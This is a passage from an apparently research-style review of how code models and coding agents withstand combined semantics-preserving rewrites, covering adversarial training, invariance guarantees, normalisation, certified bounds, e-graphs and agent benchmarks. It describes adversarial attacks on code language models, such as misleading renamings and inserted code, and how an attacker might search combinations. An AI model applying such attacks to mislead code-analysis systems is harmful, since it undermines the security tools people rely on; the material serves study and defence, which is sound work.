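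They then tested the models on programs rewritten with combinations of the six operators. The extra training improved performance in every comparison, by a median of 8.1 percentage points on clone detection and 3.6 on classifying programs by the problem they solve. Some of the test programs were in C and C++, which the extra training had not included. But the extra training recovered only part of the performance lost to the rewrites, and less than half in most cases.

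These test sets were transformed without searching for the worst combination, so an attacker who did search could probably do more damage. He and colleagues claim protection only against their own family of operators. One of the six operators replaces `x += e` with `x = x + e`, which can change a Python program's behaviour if x is a list that another variable also refers to.

### A defence that failed and one that worked

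In *XOXO*, Štorek and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defense against Greedy Cayley Graph Search, their attack that combines renamings, on three small models that detect vulnerable C functions. They ran the attack on every training function and kept one version that succeeded or, if none did, the version on which the model was least confident. They added these versions to the original data, fine-tuned the models, and attacked them again.

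| Model | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.18 | 99.35 | 259 | 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.11 | 99.93 | 229 | 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.76 | 87.42 | 177 | 444 |

The attack became more successful and faster on two of the models, though Štorek and colleagues say this may be due to chance. On CodeT5+, it needed two and a half times as many queries, and successful attacks renamed an average of 2.28 identifiers, up from 1.57. The training made that model harder to fool but didn't stop an attacker who could keep combining renamings.

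This failure doesn't contradict the results on moving from one change to five. The attack combines changes whenever a single renaming is not enough, so the training data could already have contained combinations. The models remained vulnerable to the same kind of attack that had produced their training examples.

Wang and colleagues had better results with code search. They fine-tuned a search model on requests and the correct code for each one. As wrong answers, they used code in which their attack had changed names to make it look like a good match. After this training, both versions of the attack lowered the altered code's similarity to the request on average on held-out test examples. This defence, too, covers only renaming.

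### Larger language models

Most of these experiments used models with far fewer weights than current language models. Results for larger models are harder to compare because researchers have used different kinds of change and trained the models in different ways.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of training runs, with 198 fine-tuned versions of six language models that write code. The researchers altered plain-English requests rather than programs, using typing errors, synonyms and rephrased sentences, both separately and in combination. They compared models trained on altered requests with the original models and with models fine-tuned on unaltered requests, which helps to separate the effect of the alterations from that of fine-tuning.

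Fine-tuning on altered requests usually reduced the performance lost to such changes by around 4% to 6%, and the less robust models gained most. But it also usually lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by one to three percentage points, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues tested a defence on code by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on adversarial examples of all five kinds of change they studied, then attacking it again. The training helped more against some kinds of change than others, and the model lost some accuracy.

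*ConceptCoder* (2026) adds training on concepts in code to the usual fine-tuning for vulnerability detection. The test combined two changes, replacing variable names and inserting unused calls to library functions. The new names and calls had appeared only in training examples with the opposite label, so a model that relied on them would tend to give the wrong answer. Concept training made all nine tested models more robust, and models with about three billion weights gained more than larger ones. Absolute scores were still modest, as the paper describes F1 scores above 30 out of 100 as high robustness.

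*SemRep* (2026) instead trains a language model to write versions of a program with the same behaviour before editing it. The hope is that the model can turn an unfamiliar version back into a more familiar one, or learn during training that the two are equivalent.

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they differ in how much the training and test changes overlap. Ramakrishnan et al. and He et al. trained and tested on the same kinds of change, and found protection against combinations. Hooda et al. found little protection once the attack used kinds that were not in the training. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes training on altered programs as the main defence for code models, but also warns that the protection may not extend to new attacks.

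Overlap can't explain the failure in *XOXO*, where training and attack both consisted of renamings. One likely reason is that the training examples became outdated, because Štorek and colleagues generated them only once, using the model before the defence. Fine-tuning can teach a model to resist those names while leaving it open to others, which a new search will find. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose new words repeatedly during training, which is closer to the min-max formula.

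How well the defence works probably also depends on the task. Before any attack, the three vulnerability detectors were right only about 62% of the time on a yes-or-no question. A model that has learned so little about what makes a function vulnerable may have no other reliable evidence to use when it no longer relies on names. CodeBERT was right about 90% of the time on clone detection, so the same defence might have worked better on that task, but Štorek and colleagues tried it only on vulnerability detection.

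Model size explains less, because the small seq2seq network gained a great deal from adversarial training, while CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which are also small, gained nothing in *XOXO*. Štorek and colleagues found that, among models without adversarial training, larger ones resisted attacks better than smaller ones in the same family. But *XOXO*'s attack still made the 32-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 Coder fail on about half of the HumanEval+ tasks it had solved. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) argues that larger models and more code will not solve the problem, because nothing in the training forces a model to account for what programs mean. It found that strong models' answers were unstable under five kinds of rewrite, but this does not rule out that training aimed at robustness would help.

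The strength of the final attack may matter most. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried ten five-step candidates per function, whereas the attack in *XOXO* averaged hundreds of queries and stopped as soon as one worked. Suppose training halves the chance that a candidate fools the model, from 1% to 0.5%, and that each candidate is an independent try. The defence then appears to halve the risk from an attacker with ten tries, whose success rate falls from 9.6% to 4.9%, but looks almost useless against an attacker with 500 tries, whose success rate falls only from 99.3% to 91.8%.

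## Can a defence cover every combination without trying each one?

Adversarial training makes damaging combinations rarer, but an attacker with enough queries may still find one. To rule them all out, a defence needs a property that holds for each transformation separately and therefore for every sequence of them. Exact invariance, meaning that a transformation never changes the model's output, is such a property.

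### Why exact invariance carries over

Let f(x) be the model's output on program x. Suppose that for every transformation t on a fixed list, and for every program x,

`f(t(x)) = f(x)`

An attacker applies t₁ to x to get x₁, then t₂ to get x₂, then t₃ to get x₃. No step changes the output, so f(x₃) = f(x₂) = f(x₁) = f(x). The argument works for any number of steps in any order. It also covers transformations that create sites for later ones, because the condition holds for every program, including those the attacker has already rewritten.

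High accuracy on test programs that have been transformed once does not guarantee high accuracy on combinations of transformations. The test transforms only original programs, whereas the second step of an attack transforms a program that the first step has already changed. For example, a model might be correct on every program except those with two unfamiliar names. If the test programs contain only familiar names, the model scores 100% after one renaming, which adds at most one unfamiliar name, but two renamings can make it fail on every program.

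An average score can also hide changes that a single step causes. In *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2023) reordered independent statements in functions that models had to name. CodeT5's F1 score stayed at 25.4, but 16% of its predictions changed.

A weaker condition gives a weaker guarantee. Define the margin as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, and suppose that no transformation changes the margin by more than c on any program. Then

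`margin after k steps ≥ starting margin − k · c`

If each step can shrink the margin by at most c = 0.05, a starting margin of 0.30 is still at least 0.05 after five steps, so the answer cannot change. After six steps the margin could be 0, a tie. If 0.05 instead limits the change in each probability, the margin can shrink by 0.10 per step, and the guarantee covers only two steps.

Ordinary models are far from meeting this condition. Yefet and colleagues fooled code2vec on a sorting function with a single renaming, which moved the margin by at least 1.97 out of a possible 2, so the bound is useless for code2vec. A designer who wants a guarantee has to build it into the model or train the model so that the guarantee can be proved.

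### Rewriting programs to one form

Normalisation rewrites equivalent programs to a single form before the model receives them. If a normaliser n satisfies n(t(x)) = n(x) for every program x and every transformation t on the list, then any model that receives only n(x) is exactly invariant to those transformations in any combination.

Yefet and colleagues tested a simple case on code2vec. They replaced every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol, so no renaming could affect the model. They compared this with two defences that keep most of the names. The first replaces a name only if it is very unlike the others in the function, and the second is adversarial training.

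| Defence | F1 without attack | Predictions that withstood renaming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0 |
| Hide all names | 79.98 | 100 |
| Hide all names and retrain | 90.40 | 100 |
| Hide only the name that stands out | 97.92 | 74.35 |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80 |

Retraining recovered about half of the lost accuracy, because the model learned to rely on other evidence. The true drop in accuracy may be smaller than the table shows, because Yefet and colleagues measured F1 only on functions that the original model had named correctly, so a retrained model could only lose points.

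The guarantee covers only names. The paper also reports 100% robustness to adding an unused variable, but hiding the variable's name leaves its declaration in the program, where it could still affect a model. A normaliser could delete unused code, but no algorithm can recognise all unreachable code.

Normalisers can also interfere with each other. Take two independent statements:

```python
a = 1
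b = 2
```

One normaliser renames variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on in order of appearance, which cancels any renaming. Another sorts independent statements alphabetically, which cancels any reordering. Running one after the other can still fail. If the attacker swaps the lines and the renaming runs first, the result is `v0 = 2` and `v1 = 1` instead of `v0 = 1` and `v1 = 2`, and sorting doesn't fix it. If the sorting runs first, the attacker can rename `a` to `z`, which moves that line to the end and gives the same wrong result. A normaliser that hides the names, sorts the lines and only then numbers the variables handles both attacks here. The condition n(t(x)) = n(x) therefore has to hold for the whole normaliser and every transformation on the list.

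### Building the symmetry into the model

Pei and colleagues built the invariance into the network. Their transformer, SYMC, gives the same output when independent statements are reordered.

A transformer compares every part of its input with every other part, and normally also receives their positions. Without positions, it would treat all orderings alike, including those that change what the program does. SYMC replaces the positions with distances in a dependence graph, which connects two statements if one uses the other's result or controls whether it runs. For each pair of statements, the model receives the lengths of the longest paths from their closest common ancestor in the graph to each statement.

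Swapping `x = 2` and `y = 4` also swaps the model's internal representations of the two statements, but doesn't otherwise change them. This property is called equivariance, or r(g(p)) = g(r(p)), where p is the program, r computes the representations and g reorders the statements. A final step that ignores order, such as averaging the representations, then makes the output invariant to the reordering.

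The permitted reorderings form a group, which means that applying two in a row gives another permitted reordering and that each has an inverse. The proof covers the whole group, so it covers every sequence. But it applies only to reorderings that leave the graph's connections unchanged. If a later line uses `x` but not `y`, swapping the two assignments is still harmless, but the proof as stated doesn't cover it.

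In the tests, reordering changed none of the function names that SYMC predicted, compared with 14% for WizardCoder, 18% for Code Llama and 43% for GPT-4. SYMC had the highest F1 score, at 36.3 against 33.9 for WizardCoder, so the guarantee did not reduce accuracy on this task. On another task, predicting which region of memory an instruction uses, SYMC scored 14.5% higher than a version of itself that ignored order completely. A model that is invariant to too many changes loses information it needs, as it does when names are hidden.

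SYMC has no guarantee for transformations outside the group. Code Llama did 10% better than SYMC on a set of other rewrites, such as renaming and converting loops. Pei and colleagues attribute this to Code Llama's training on ordinary text as well as code. They say the method could extend to renaming, which has an inverse, but inserting and deleting code would need a different mathematical framework. The short proof at the start of this section doesn't require inverses, so a model that was invariant to insertions would still be safe against sequences of them, but such a model is difficult to build.

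SYMC also depends on the program analysis that produces the graph. To be safe, the analysis treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so the model misses some harmless reorderings.

### Using less of the program, or giving no answer

If a prediction depends on only a few parts of a program, no combination of changes to the other parts can affect it. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) applies this idea to models that predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether a variable holds a number or text. To predict the type of `parseInt(hex, radix)`, for example, a model may need only the function's name and the number of arguments.

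They represent the program as a graph in which information travels along the edges, and remove as many edges as possible without making the predictions much worse. They decide whether to keep an edge based only on its kind and the kinds of node at its two ends. If the decision depended on the whole program, an attacker could influence the model by changing which edges were kept.

The model can also abstain when it is uncertain. The researchers train a first model to answer only the easy cases, add its predicted types to the program, and train a second model on the remaining cases. Each model can use a different small part of the program. They combine this with adversarial training, which alone raised robustness by only 0.2 to 7 percentage points.

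With abstention, the best version was 99.93% accurate and 99.98% robust, but it answered only about 30% of the cases. Abstaining counts as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100%. Of the cases this version originally answered correctly, 90% stayed correct under every change the attack tried, and the attack could make the model abstain on the other 10%. This matters if the model is supposed to raise an alarm, because an attacker could still stop it from answering.

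When a model had to answer every case, the full method raised robustness from 52.1% to 67.0% and accuracy from 86.7% to 87.7%. The robustness figures come from an attack that tried up to 1,000 rounds of renaming and 300 of structural changes, so they do not prove robustness to every permitted change. Bielik and Vechev note that the remaining part of a program is sometimes small enough to test every permitted change to it, which would prove that prediction robust.

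### Bounding a whole set of changes at once

Certified training aims for a proof even when the model's output changes. It calculates limits that contain the outputs for all the altered inputs, without running the model on each one.

Suppose a model represents one word by a number u and another by v, and computes the score 4u − v, where a positive score means the correct answer. Replacing the words with synonyms can put u anywhere from 0.10 to 0.15 and v anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The lowest possible score is 4 × 0.10 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the model answers correctly for every combination. With 20 words and three options for each, one calculation like this covers about 3.5 billion texts.

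The limits are often too wide. If a network computes u − u, the result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −0.05 to 0.05. Over many layers, this excess can grow until the range includes wrong answers that no real input produces, and the proof fails even though the model may be robust.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, let the user specify the permitted changes as a list such as

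`{(delete a minor word, 2), (replace a word with a synonym, 2)}`

A3T trains a model against any combination of up to two deletions and two synonym substitutions. It searches for the worst deletions and uses intervals to cover the synonyms. A search gives a lower limit on the worst loss because it may miss the worst case, while intervals give an upper limit. Combining the two gives neither limit, so A3T makes models more robust but does not prove that they are robust.

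The researchers could still check robustness by testing every permitted version of each text. On short film reviews, with up to two deletions, two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions, an ordinary model classified 42.4% of reviews correctly in every version. Training on examples from a gradient attack raised this to 51.0%, and A3T raised it to 59.8%. A3T lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 82.4% to 77.7%.

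*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents ARC, a later method that does provide proofs, for recurrent networks. When texts start with the same words, as "to the movie" and "to the film" do, ARC computes the network's running summary of those words only once. It also merges the summaries of different texts into one range. For example, merging the ranges 1 to 2 and 10 to 12 gives 1 to 12, which is less precise but keeps the number of ranges small. For a fixed list of changes, the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

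The model was trained for up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions, then evaluated with more of each allowed. The table gives the percentage of reviews that the model classified correctly in every permitted version.

| Limit for each kind of change | Proved by ARC | Found by testing every version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 67.3 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 64.0 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 61.9 |
| 4 | 45.0 | too many versions |
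| 5 | 41.7 | too many versions |

With a limit of five, a review can have around 10¹⁰ versions, yet ARC processed the whole test set in a few minutes. The proofs also cover larger combinations than those used in training. But the model has to be trained for this kind of proof. For an ordinarily trained network with a limit of two, ARC could prove only 0.5% of reviews robust, although testing every version showed that 55.1% were.

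Zhang and colleagues tested ARC on reviews. Programs would be harder because renaming a variable changes all its occurrences together, whereas ARC's transformations replace separate pieces of text. Treating each occurrence as a separate replacement would give a valid but wide limit, because it would include broken programs in which the names no longer match. ARC also applies its changes only to non-overlapping parts of the original text, so it does not cover a transformation that rewrites code inserted by an earlier one.

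Model size is another obstacle, because most formal methods work only on models much smaller than those in use (*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, 2025). Randomised smoothing scales better because it needs only the model's outputs on many randomly altered inputs. If one answer wins by a large enough margin, we can show statistically that small changes to the input cannot overturn it. However, *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, explains that the standard guarantees concern numbers added to the input, such as noise added to pixels. They therefore do not cover changes such as rewriting a loop.

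SAFER adapts smoothing to text and covers word substitution. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which allowed up to two words to be replaced with synonyms, SAFER certified 86.7% of reviews and ARC certified 79.6%. However, SAFER's certificates are statistical, require thousands of runs per review, and do not cover insertions or deletions.

### Storing all the combinations in one graph

Compiler writers have another way to avoid trying sequences one by one. When a compiler replaces one expression with another, it normally discards the old version, which a later optimisation may have needed. *egg* (Willsey, Nandi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example `(a × 2) / 2`. A compiler can replace `a × 2` with the faster `a << 1`, which shifts the binary digits of `a` one place to the left. But then it can no longer cancel the two 2s and reduce the expression to `a`.

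Equality saturation, which Tate and colleagues proposed in 2009, solves this by keeping every version. It stores them in an e-graph, which groups equivalent expressions into classes. The parts of an expression are themselves classes, so one entry can stand for many expressions. The e-graph for `(a × 2) / 2` starts with four classes:

```
A = { a }
B = { 2 }
C = { A × B }
D = { C / B }
```

The shift rule adds `A << E` to class C, where E is a new class containing 1. Class D now represents both `(a × 2) / 2` and `(a << 1) / 2`, although D itself has not changed. Another rule turns `(x × y) / z` into `x × (y / z)`, which adds `A × (B / B)` to D. Since 2 / 2 is 1, `B / B` joins class E. Finally, anything times 1 is itself, so D and A merge:

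```
A = { a,  A × E,  C / B }
B = { 2 }
C = { A × B,  A << E }
E = { 1,  B / B }
```

Applying these rules again adds nothing, so the graph is saturated. The order of the rules no longer matters, because none of them removes anything. The graph has eight entries but represents infinitely many expressions, since A contains `A × E` and therefore expressions such as `a × 1` and `a × 1 × 1`. Even without such loops, if a program has 40 expressions with two forms each, 80 entries for those forms represent 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, programs.

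### Why the worst program is hard to extract

A compiler next extracts the best program, meaning the one with the lowest score. This is easy if an expression's score is a fixed amount for its outermost operation plus the scores of its parts. The compiler finds the lowest-scoring entry in each class, starting from the smallest parts, and never has to reconsider a choice. If every choice added a fixed amount to the loss, an attacker could find the program with the highest loss in much the same way, with a limit on length to exclude endless expressions.

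A neural network's loss does not split up this way. Suppose an attacker can rewrite `run + 1` as `1 + run` and `bit == 1` as `1 == bit` in `longest_run`. The original program has a loss of 0.11, the first change alone lowers it to 0.09, the second alone lowers it to 0.10, and both together raise it to 1.6. Choosing the best form in each class separately would keep the original program and miss the pair. The subset-sum problem described earlier can also be encoded in an e-graph, with a two-way choice for each number, so extraction for an arbitrary loss is NP-hard. The e-graph stores the candidates compactly, but the attacker still has to search them.

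A brief literature search found no attack on code models that uses equality saturation, but the search was too small to show that none exists. An attacker could combine an e-graph with one of the searches described earlier, or choose candidates using a simple additive estimate of the loss and then run the model on them.

Names would also be a problem for such an attack, because an e-graph chooses the form of each part independently, while a renaming has to change every occurrence in the same way. Loops are difficult too. *HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses e-graphs to check that a compiler's changes preserve behaviour. It found that fixed rules could not describe changes such as splitting one loop into two nested loops, so the tool has to generate rules for each program.

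Large programs may never reach saturation. *LLM-Guided Strategy Synthesis for Scalable Equality Saturation* (2026) reports that applying all rules at once can quickly make the graph too large to handle. If the graph reaches its size limit before saturation, the order of the rules matters again. *Optimizing Tensor Computation Graphs with Equality Saturation and Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) therefore uses tree search to choose which rules to apply while building the graph. This brings back part of the search that equality saturation was supposed to remove.

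A defender could use an e-graph as a normaliser. If every rule also works in reverse and the graph saturates, all programs that the rules connect produce the same set of candidates. A fixed cost function with a fixed way of breaking ties then picks the same program from that set every time, and a model that receives only this program is exactly invariant to every combination of the rules. This extraction step is easy because the defender can choose an additive cost function. If the graph stops growing before it saturates, two equivalent programs may end up in different forms, and the guarantee no longer holds.

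## How do current coding agents cope with combined changes?

Most models in the earlier experiments received one program and returned one answer. A coding agent works inside a framework, software that lets the language model search a repository, read files, run commands and edit code. An agent can therefore deal with confusing code in ways a classifier can't, such as running a function to see what it does or removing the changes before it starts work.

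### Why few researchers search for the worst combination

Each query to an agent is a whole working session, whereas a small classifier answers in a fraction of a second. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues limit each run to $2 or 100 steps. At up to $2 per run, trying each of the 80,002 single changes to `longest_run` once would cost up to about $160,000. BeamAttack averages 1,690 queries, which would cost up to $3,380 per program.

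Chance failures are also common. One agent in the same study failed in 36.7% of its runs on unchanged code, so a search that stopped at the first failure would often stop at a harmless change.

Most researchers test either a few compositions chosen in advance or random ones. Mahmud and colleagues didn't even search over the settings of their random generator, because testing one agent at one setting took 2,160 runs. Such studies therefore give only a lower bound on the damage a search could do.

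### Insertions that do more damage together

*Capture the Flags* has the clearest comparison between single changes and a combination. Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues took 16 security exercises written in Python and turned each into 24 versions with the same solution. In each exercise, the agent has to recover hidden text called a flag, for example by reversing a simple cipher. The researchers tested 13 agent configurations, built on nine models from 2025 such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, five times on every version. This gave 1,040 attempts for each kind of change.

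The changes included renaming and four kinds of insertion. The combined version contains all four kinds of insertion, but fewer of each, to keep the program about as long as one with a single kind. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Inserted code | Original names | New names | Lost through renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 97.3 | 0.7 |
| Comments | 97.0 | 96.1 | 0.9 |
| Conditionals | 95.1 | 91.0 | 4.1 |
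| Functions | 94.3 | 89.4 | 4.9 |
| Loops | 88.5 | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| All four | 64.0 | 55.7 | 8.3 |

The four insertions lowered success by 34.0 points when they were in the same program, about twice the 17.1-point sum of their separate effects. The amount of inserted code is unlikely to explain the difference, because the lengths were similar. Nesting may explain some of it, because later insertions can go inside earlier ones.

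Renaming also did more damage in combination, lowering performance by 8.3 points in code with all four insertions, compared with 0.7 points in otherwise unchanged code. One possible reason is that familiar names help an agent tell the original code from the inserted code, but Honarvar and colleagues didn't test this.

The averages overstate how robust the agents were on the harder exercises. Three of the 16 exercises need little more than running the supplied script, and agents almost always solved them whatever the changes. With all four insertions and new names, the success rate was 55.7% across all 16 exercises, but only about 45% on the other 13 if we count those three as always solved.

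The researchers also applied an external obfuscation tool that renames everything, encrypts text and compresses the code. The tool alone lowered the success rate to 28.4%, of which the three easy exercises probably account for almost 19 points. When the researchers applied renaming, insertions or both before the tool, the rates were between 22.9% and 28.8%. Combining changes made little difference because most attempts already failed with the tool alone.

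### Changes from real projects that overlap

Zhu and colleagues study combinations of code changes as a defence. Attackers can use agents to look for security flaws in published software, and its developers may not be able to afford an equally thorough search. Rewriting the code could slow the attackers while the developers look for flaws to repair.

The idea came from comparing neighbouring versions of the same project. An agent often found a flaw in one version but missed it in the next, although both versions behaved the same way. In one networking library, the only difference was that a later version had moved two function calls into separate files.

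The researchers tested the 21 most common of their 48 kinds of change, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. These came from about 2,000 C and C++ commits, which are saved changes in a project's history. A language model applied each change, and the researchers kept only versions that passed several behaviour checks and still contained the flaw. The agents then had to find the flaw and create an input that triggered it.

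The tests covered nine pairings of models and frameworks. The average success rate was 32.8% on the original code and 19.1% after one of these natural changes. Six synthetic changes from earlier robustness tests, such as renaming and adding dead code, lowered the rate only to 26.9%.

Most tests of combinations used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex framework. The next table gives its success rates. The last column converts each rate to a number of successes, assuming 30 runs per rate. The rate for the third pair was calculated from the published average for pairs.

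| Changes | Success (%) | Successes in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 19 |
| A: move repeated code into a shared function | 33.3 | 10 |
| B: check the values that functions return | 36.7 | 11 |
| C: move fixed calculations out of loops | 33.3 | 10 |
| A and B | 26.7 | 8 |
| A and C | 23.3 | 7 |
| B and C | 30.0 | 9 |
| A, B and C | 20.0 | 6 |

The average success rate was 34.4% with one change, 26.7% with two and 20.0% with all three. Every combination lowered the rate more than any of its changes did alone, but the first change had the largest effect. It lowered the rate by an average of 28.9 points, compared with 7.8 for the second and 6.7 for the third.

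The effects of these changes overlap, unlike those of the insertions in the security exercises. Their separate drops add up to 86.7 points, more than the original success rate, so a fairer comparison assumes that each change independently removes the same share of successes as it does alone. All three together would then leave a success rate of about 10%, half the measured rate.

The same agent's results on three synthetic changes don't follow the pattern. Its success rate was 53.3% after removing comments, 46.7% after adding dead code and 30.0% after renaming. With all three changes combined, it was 33.3%, slightly higher than with renaming alone.

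That exception probably amounts to a single run. The paper doesn't state the number of tasks in its main test, but the rates move in steps of 3.3 points, which fits ten tasks with three runs each. Its size measurements also cover 18 code bases for most changes, and eight of those appear to come from a separate test, which leaves ten. If so, the agent succeeded in ten of 30 runs with the three synthetic changes and in nine with renaming alone. The largest further drop from combining natural changes, which the paper describes as 40%, is also small in absolute terms, from ten successes to six.

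Another pair of natural changes did interact strongly. One adds locks around shared data, and the other turns functions into templates, which work for several data types. Zhu and colleagues tested the pair on two models in Anthropic's framework Claude Code.

| Model | Original (%) | Locks (%) | Templates (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 |

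The locks alone made both models succeed more often, so a greedy search would have rejected that change at the first step and missed the combination of locks and templates. With Sonnet 5, however, the combination caused only one more failed run in 30 than templates alone.

### Random combinations in whole repositories

Mahmud and colleagues tested a more ordinary use of agents, which is repairing reported software issues. They took 54 tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, in which a project's tests decide whether the agent's repair works. They also developed a small programming language, VDL, for describing how to draw rewritten repositories at random. In simplified form, the program behind their experiments is:

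```
choose 3 of the 14 transformations at random
for each chosen transformation:
    draw a probability p between 0 and 1
    select every file that the reference repair changes
    select each other file with probability p
    rewrite 70% of the available sites in each selected file
```

A tester can run different experiments by making small edits to such a program. For example, a tester could exclude the files that need repair from the changes, to test whether changing the surrounding code is enough to mislead an agent. The VDL program also defines the probability of each combination, so it is clear which combinations an average covers.

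Each of four models ran in two frameworks on both benchmarks, which gave 16 configurations. For every task, an agent ran 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 random variants. The study took 17,280 runs in total.

Agents resolved a smaller share of issues in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop, the 6.7 points mentioned earlier, was for Claude Opus 4.5 in the mini-SWE-agent framework on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of that drop, so an average can hide a large effect on a few tasks.

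The ranking of models by robustness depended on the framework. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest loss of any model, but 5.2 points in OpenCode, the largest. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus lost the most in mini-SWE-agent and the least in OpenCode. A developer who chose the most robust model in one framework could therefore find it the least robust in the other.

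On average, agents in mini-SWE-agent lost fewer points than agents in OpenCode, both on Verified (1.25 versus 1.65) and on Pro (1.88 versus 3.65). Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds many specialised tools and can pass parts of a task to other agents.

Stronger models weren't consistently more robust. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of single natural changes in Claude Code, Claude Mythos 5.2 had the highest success rate on the original code but also the largest relative drop, at 55.3% compared with 30.1% for Sonnet 5.

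Mahmud and colleagues describe a version of the experiment that applies one transformation at a time, but they haven't run it. Their results therefore show how random combinations affect an agent, but not whether three transformations together do more damage than expected from their separate effects.

*AgentXploit* (2026), a paper on automated security testing of AI agents, also found a small effect. Its test combined three changes to a repository: renaming functions, classes and local variables; removing comments; and moving the relevant file. Over 60 runs on 20 tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 71.7% to 68.3%. In four cases the agent succeeded only before the changes, and in two it succeeded only after them. The test included no larger structural changes.

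Older models that answer in one step often did much worse. Xu and colleagues ran 25 tests on clone detectors with initial F1 scores above 90. Their full composition of transformations lowered the score by at least 10 points in 21 of those tests. The comparison with agents is loose because the tasks and the amounts of rewriting differ. An agent repairing a large project also has many unchanged lines to work from. In Mahmud and colleagues' variants, the sites chosen for changes covered a median of only about 7% to 8% of the source lines.

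### Why renaming has such different effects

Renaming lowered agents' scores by 0.7 points in the security exercises, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by 33.3 points in Zhu and colleagues' test. The choice of names probably explains part of this difference. Honarvar and colleagues used random names, either programming terms or meaningless strings. Zhu and colleagues had a language model choose the names, and it tended to pick plausible but misleading ones.

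They also compared these names with names from a fixed rule. It made little difference whether a language model or a rule applied four other synthetic changes, but for renaming, the language model's version did more damage. This fits Shen and colleagues' earlier finding that misleading names can draw a model towards the wrong answer, while meaningless ones only remove a clue.

The tasks also differ. The security exercises are short programs, which an agent can often understand or run without relying on names. In a large C project, the agent has to choose which of many functions to read, and misleading names can lead it to read the wrong ones.

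### More work or wrong answers

Combined changes often make an agent do more work before they make it fail. In the security exercises, agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original versions, 4,535 after renaming and 8,776 after the combined insertions. Much of the increase came from commands that search for text or print selected lines, which the agents used to find the few relevant parts of the program instead of reading all of it.

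This extra work used up the agents' token budgets. Each run was limited to 200,000 tokens, and reaching that limit caused 97.9% of all failures in the study. Submitting three wrong flags caused only 1.1%. Some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with a larger budget. Switching four of the models to a high reasoning setting made little difference.

Mahmud and colleagues also found that, for the SWE-bench Verified issues that agents resolved, the average cost rose in all eight configurations, by up to 23.0%. The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%, so a large part of the extra cost came from processing more text in each step. A benchmark that counts only resolved issues would not measure this increase.

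In Zhu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, most failures were wrong answers. In 80% of the 109 failed runs they examined on code with single natural changes, the agent stopped after producing an input that didn't trigger the flaw. In the other 20%, it ran out of budget. The failed runs averaged 7,091 output tokens, compared with 8,685 for successful runs on the original code.

The instructions may have contributed to these wrong answers. They limited the agent to reading the source code, without compiling or running the project, so it couldn't check whether its input worked. An agent that could run the project might have noticed the failure and continued.

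Raising the agent's spending limit from $2 to $4 per run increased its success rate to about 42% on code with one of six particularly effective natural changes. Raising the limit to $8 brought no further gain. On the original code, the success rate stayed at about 63% from $2 upwards.

In individual runs, harmless changes misled agents that had all the tools they needed. Two of Mahmud and colleagues' 14 transformations insert inert code containing words from the issue description. In one run, Opus searched for such a word and found several of these insertions, which misled it. In another run, a test failed after Kimi K2.5 had edited the code. Kimi attributed the failure to a piece of text that a transformation had split in two, and submitted its own faulty repair unchanged.

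### Agents that reverse transformations

Some agents recognise that someone has rewritten the code and try to restore it. Mahmud and colleagues found that agents often did this with git, the software that stores a project's earlier versions. The researchers tried to make this less common by limiting how many files each inserted word could affect, but it still happened in the final experiments. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 checked the project's history, found the transformations in the latest commit, and reverted them all before making its repair.

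A run like this barely tests how well the agent understands rewritten code, because the agent ends up working on the original. The result is still realistic if the agent's user would also have access to the project's history. An attacker who has only the published code would not have that history.

Other agents simplify the changed code as they go. Opus reported finding and correcting rewritten code in several places while working on an issue. This makes the repair larger, and each extra edit could break something.

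In the security exercises, some agents wrote scripts to reverse the external tool's compression. Honarvar and colleagues compared two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 on the same exercise. In one, the script worked and the agent solved the exercise fairly easily. In the other, the first script had a syntax error, and the agent tried several other approaches before it wrote a correct script. By then it had too few tokens left in its budget to finish.

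Zhu and colleagues tested reversal directly by adding a first stage, in which GPT-5.6 Sol could spend up to $8 rewriting the transformed code to make the flaw easier to find. The usual $2 search followed. In one version they told the agent nothing about the defence, in another they told it that someone had transformed the code, and in a third they also named the transformation.

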